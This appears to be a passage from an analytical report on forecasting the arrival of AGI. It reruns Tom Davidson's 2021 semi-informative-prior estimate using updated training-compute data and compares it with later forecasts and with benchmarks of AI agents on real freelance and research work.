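To raise the probability of transformative AI by 2060 from 13% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence about seven times as likely if the AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Starting from 1%, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely. Karnofsky therefore needs much weaker evidence if he starts from Davidson's figures, but a sevenfold update is still substantial. It has to come from the survey, Cotra's model or some other evidence about AI itself.

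Karnofsky's numbers suggest that he didn't give the report the same weight as his other sources. His figure is close to Davidson's for 2036 but about four times as high for 2060. A plain average of the three sources for 2060 would be about 38%, and he gives about 50%, the same as the survey. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked him to state how much weight he gave each source. It also pointed out that six of the nine pieces linked in his summary table were Open Philanthropy's own analyses, as he had partly acknowledged.

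Karnofsky wrote that some of the reviews contained significant disagreements, but that none seemed to show a report contradicting a clear expert consensus. This is a weak test, because he also said that no field of experts on the subject existed. He granted that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. But he thought that waiting for a mature field would waste years in which people could act, and that publicity was the best way to attract a good rebuttal if there was one. He believed his hypothesis more strongly after the reviews.

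### Did Open Philanthropy rely on it?

Others later argued about how much such reports had shaped what Open Philanthropy believed and funded. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, invited people to correct his account in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One commenter, who claimed some non-public knowledge of the organisation, agreed that it was fair to say that around 2020 it had a median timeline of about 30 years and saw a 10% chance of utter ruin from AI. But the commenter thought Open Philanthropy had published the reports to advance the discussion rather than to promote those beliefs, and that the beliefs had made little difference to its grants for technical research.

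That is one person's recollection, and it fits awkwardly with Karnofsky's statement that the organisation had developed its picture of AI timelines "to inform our longtermist grantmaking". But the figures in Davidson's report support the commenter, who recalled that only Cotra's work gave a median of about 30 years and that Davidson's 2021 timelines were significantly longer. Davidson's central estimate gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, so its median is not in this century. If Open Philanthropy's timelines were too long, Davidson's 8% can't have been their main source, though it may have made a figure of about 10% look moderate.

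### What Davidson did next

Davidson never offered the 8% as his full view. He told readers to lower the probability for the next few years, because the AI systems of 2021 were plainly not close to matching people at running a company or doing scientific research. Assuming no AGI by the end of 2025 lowered his central figure for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. He thought readers should raise the estimate to the extent that they trusted expert surveys and Cotra's model, and that economic trends could move it either way. He also thought they should rely less on his report the more confidence they had in such evidence.

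In a separate 2021 report, Davidson asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, and found no good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. Two of the academic economists who reviewed the report thought such growth very unlikely, and one of them, Dietrich Vollrath, described the probability as "Like 0% low".

Davidson's next large model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), starts with the evidence he excluded in 2021. Its inputs include an estimate, based partly on Cotra's work, of how much training compute AGI would require, and an estimate of how much less would be enough for AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks. He then projected spending, computer hardware and algorithms. In the model, AI takes over more of the research as it improves, which brings the next improvements sooner. The 2021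 formula has no such feedback because it uses a forecast of research growth made in advance.

The main output is also different. Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He gave about a 50% chance that it would be less than three years and about a 25% chance that it would be less than one. The model can also produce arrival dates, which the commenter in Yudkowsky's thread remembered as significantly earlier than Cotra's.

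Davidson continued this work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth asked whether AI systems doing AI research could keep accelerating progress without more hardware. The answer depends on how quickly research gets harder, which Jones's equation in the 2021 report also describes. If AI does the research, the number of researchers L grows in proportion to the level of technology A, so the rate of progress δLA^φ becomes proportional to A^(1+φ). Progress then speeds up whenever φ is above zero, meaning earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

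Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much AI progress might accelerate once AI had fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These figures are conditional on the automation having happened, so they are neither a forecast of when AGI will arrive nor a retraction of the 8%. Davidson could expect AGI soon today and still think that 8% was a reasonable answer for someone who had spent the years since 1956 in isolation.

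## How do its assumptions and its 8% compare with what has happened since?

By the end of 2026, Davidson's isolated forecaster will have had six more yearly updates. Each time, the forecaster learns that nobody has built AGI and that the field is putting in more effort than before. We can compare the increase in effort with what Davidson assumed in 2021, then enter both facts into his formula.

### Compute and spending

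The largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. The company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10^23 operations, so the record rose nearly 1,700-fold, or by 3.2 factors of ten. Davidson's conservative case for 2036, with $100 million of spending and computation 100 times cheaper, was a rise of 3.3 factors of ten. AI developers achieved almost all of that increase in five years instead of sixteen.

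They also passed 10^24 operations, the point by which AGI had an even chance of having arrived under the lifetime anchor. GPT-3 was close in 2020, and GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists among the models that used more than 10^25, was well past it in 2023. Passing this point without AGI is only weak evidence against the anchor, under which AGI was equally likely to need more compute. The anchor also measures progress in factors of ten, starting from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956. Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute as the halfway point of 10^24, but by this measure it is only about 15% further along. Calculated from 1956, the anchor's chance of AGI by Grok 4's level of compute is 53%.

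Spending is harder to date, because developers rarely publish what a run cost. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of hardware and energy costs. The most expensive run it shows up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore cost tens of millions, and the record passed $100 million some time after it, probably by early 2025, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released.

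The chart doesn't yet show a run costing $1 billion, Davidson's central assumption for 2036. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected developers to come close to that in 2024. On the paper's own trend, the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027, nine years earlier than Davidson assumed. Compute per dollar also seems to have grown faster than he assumed. If Grok 4 cost less than $1 billion, a dollar bought at least eight times as much training compute as it had for GPT-3, while his assumption implies about four times by 2025. However, the two cost estimates may not include the same things.

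The largest run may also have become a worse measure of effort. Davidson would ideally have counted all the compute ever used in AI research and development, and he chose the largest run because it was easier to measure and forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. That is about 90 times its 2023 rate, a much steeper rise than the tenfold increase in the cost of the largest run. (Some of this money presumably pays for serving customers.)

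The largest run also doesn't necessarily produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI scores Grok 4 at 147 and GPT-5, released a month later, at 150.

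### Rerunning the formula

The calculations below are original to this report. They use Davidson's formula and his central first-trial probability of 1/300, but update the number of failed trials so far and the number still to come.

With calendar-year trials, there are now 70 failures and ten years left, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or 2.6%.

In 2021 the estimate was 16/379. The denominator hasn't changed because it includes every trial up to the deadline, past or future. Each year without AGI lowers the estimate by 1/379, about a quarter of a percentage point. With researcher-year trials, if the field has kept growing at 11% a year, the chance falls from 8% to 5%.

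For compute, we can use the exchange-rate method, which treats one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of compute. If each 1% rise in compute is a trial, the rule starts with 6,330 virtual failures. There were 4,090 real failures by GPT-3, and each further tenfold increase in compute adds 231. As a check, the 3.3 factors of ten in Davidson's conservative case add about 760 trials, which gives a probability of 760/(6,330 + 4,090 + 760), or 6.8%, close to his 7%. The growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 adds about 740 real failures, bringing their total to 4,830.

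The number of trials still to come depends on a projection. On current trends, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, training runs could reach about 10^29 operations by 2030. The median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) then slows down, with investment growing 20% a year and compute per dollar 30% a year. Six years at those rates multiply compute by 14, which gives about 1.4 × 10^30 operations in 2036. This is about twice what Davidson's aggressive case assumed, with its $100 billion training run. It is also about 3.5 factors of ten above Grok 4, so there are about 800 trials to come, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is

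800/(6,330 + 4,830 + 800) = 6.7%.

The table shows the effect of the better compute figures separately from the effect of the six years without AGI. The last column combines all of Davidson's update rules, starting with his original weights and revising them to account for the fact that AGI has not arrived.

| Forecast for 2036 | Compute rule (exchange rate) | All rules combined |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 2021, assuming $1 billion of spending in 2036 | 9% | 7.4% |
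| Made in 2021, with actual compute to date and Epoch AI's projection | 13% | 9% |
| Made at the end of 2026, with the same compute and no AGI | 6.7% | 4.9% |

If Davidson had foreseen the growth in compute, his central estimate would have been about 9% instead of 8%. The change is small despite the large error in the inputs because the formula depends on the number of tenfold increases in compute, and more than 17 had already occurred without AGI when he wrote.

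Other projections don't change the answer much either. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, the largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030 instead of $200 billion, and investment then stops growing. If compute falls in proportion, the exchange-rate rule gives 4.3%. The aggressive scenario, with a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030, gives 8.3%.

There are reasons to expect something below the median. Epoch AI has argued that longer lead times could delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't keep up the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth in compute would take until about 2050. A company may also have already trained a larger model than Grok 4 without disclosing it. A run four times as large would lower the 6.7% to 5.5%, since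 more of the trials would already have failed.

For the exchange-rate rule to give a 50% chance by 2036, compute would have to rise by another 48 factors of ten. Raising the first-trial probability to 1/100, the top of Davidson's preferred range, increases the rule's estimate only to about 10%. Davidson also tried spreading the probability evenly over the factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41, but left this out of his final mixture. With 20% held back for larger amounts of compute, as before, it gives 18%, the highest result. A forecaster who puts AGI by 2036 at 50% must therefore be using either very different starting assumptions or evidence that the formula leaves out.

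### Why other forecasters moved the other way

The rerun's 4.9% is close to the 4.6% that Davidson calculated in advance for the case where AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, because larger training runs have roughly offset another year of failure. Many other forecasters raised their probabilities over the same period, even though AGI hadn't arrived.

They could also see what AI systems had learned to do. The isolated forecaster gets the same answer, "no AGI", whether the best systems can barely write a paragraph or can do much of a programmer's job. Davidson was right that the excluded evidence should lower the odds for the first few years after 2021. He added that how much to lower them, and for how long, should depend on how far systems were from AGI, how fast they were improving, how steady progress would be, and how confident one was about all three. A forecaster who sees the gap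 to AGI closing quickly can raise the odds for the 2030s for the same reasons.

The evidence has to be strong to outweigh the prior. Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 5% to 50% takes evidence that is about 19 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

Davidson also described situations in which his method isn't worth using. If Apple has already announced the release date of the next iPhone, for example, there is no need for a prior. He thought the method less useful when people can measure how far they have come towards a goal and how fast they are moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. He also gave the example of a large Mars colony, where we would see clear signs long before it existed, so their absence tells us more than a count of past failures. Whether AI progress now resembles the transistor case depends on whether anyone can say what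 fraction of the way to AGI a given score represents.

### What the later forecasts are forecasts of

Cotra, whose work on biological anchors Davidson drew on, brought the median date for transformative AI sharply forward, to about 2040, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). This was partly because Cotra now had a somewhat lower bar for what counts as transformative.

AI researchers' timelines also shortened between 2022 and 2023, according to surveys that Katja Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In 2022, the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In 2023, the date was 2047. But when researchers in the 2023 survey estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. Such a large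 gap between answers to similar questions is a reason not to read much into either exact year.

Forecasts from 2026 differ even more in what they cover. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In November, the news site Digg reported a provisional probability from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for "Minimal AGI", roughly an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published.

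| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Estimate | Compared with Davidson's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | AGI | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 | |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 | Easier |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | About 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 | Easier |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2060 | Harder |
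| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Harder |
| Experts, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals | Median 2050, if it comes this century | Easier in skill, stricter in covering every occupation |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it comes this century | The same |
| Legg, 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Easier |
| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Harder, if it includes physical work |

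Much of the gap between Legg's 65% and Davidson's 8% comes from their different definitions of AGI. Legg's AGI has to do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do, while Davidson's has to match any human at virtually any cognitive task and cost no more than the human. A system could meet Legg's definition years before it met Davidson's, depending on how hard it is to get from typical to expert performance.

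The researchers' milestone differs from Davidson's AGI in the opposite direction, because it requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, better than people. Anyone who expects that by 2047 should expect Davidson's AGI at least as soon. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave this harder milestone a 10% chance by 2027, more than the 8% Davidson gave AGI by 2036.

The Forecasting Research Institute's medians are far earlier than Davidson's central median, which falls after 2100, but only the Institute's assume that the milestone comes this century. On the same assumption, Davidson's median would be about 2046, the date by which half of his 20% probability of AGI by 2100 has accumulated, judging by his figures for 2036 and 2060. Removing the probability that his central model gave to the years up to 2026 moves that date to about 2053. So if AGI comes this century, the 2026 panel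 expects it only a few years earlier than a formula that uses no information about AI. A full comparison would also need the panel's probability that the milestone comes this century.

Erdil's forecast differs more clearly from the formula's, although Erdil expects a longer wait than many people in the field. In the same debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. With calendar-year trials, Davidson's formula gives a 0.5% chance that AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028. Even if some of Erdil's 20% covers systems too expensive to meet Davidson's definition, most of the gap between the two figures must come from evidence about AI itself.

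### How far current systems are from the definition

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

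This is very fast progress on a task close to what Davidson had in mind, since it compares AI with paid human work. But the best reported system still falls short on more than half of the projects. Matching one professional on a self-contained job is also easier than matching any human at virtually any cognitive task, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether the AI was cheaper.

Epoch AI ran a smaller test in November 2026, using tasks from its own work. None of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. They struggled to identify the most important findings, and they preferred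 their own output to better work by people. These tasks come from a single research institute, so the results are weak evidence about other work, such as accountancy or customer service. But Davidson's AGI would also have to do research, so these results suggest that it doesn't exist yet.

The two tests also show why progress towards AGI is harder to measure than transistor counts. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but they were 17 points apart on the real work in the Remote Labor Index. A forecaster could extend the Remote Labor Index's rise and expect AI to match professionals on nearly all such projects within a few years. To estimate a date for AGI, the forecaster would also need to know how much of human cognitive work the projects leave out, and how much harder the rest is.
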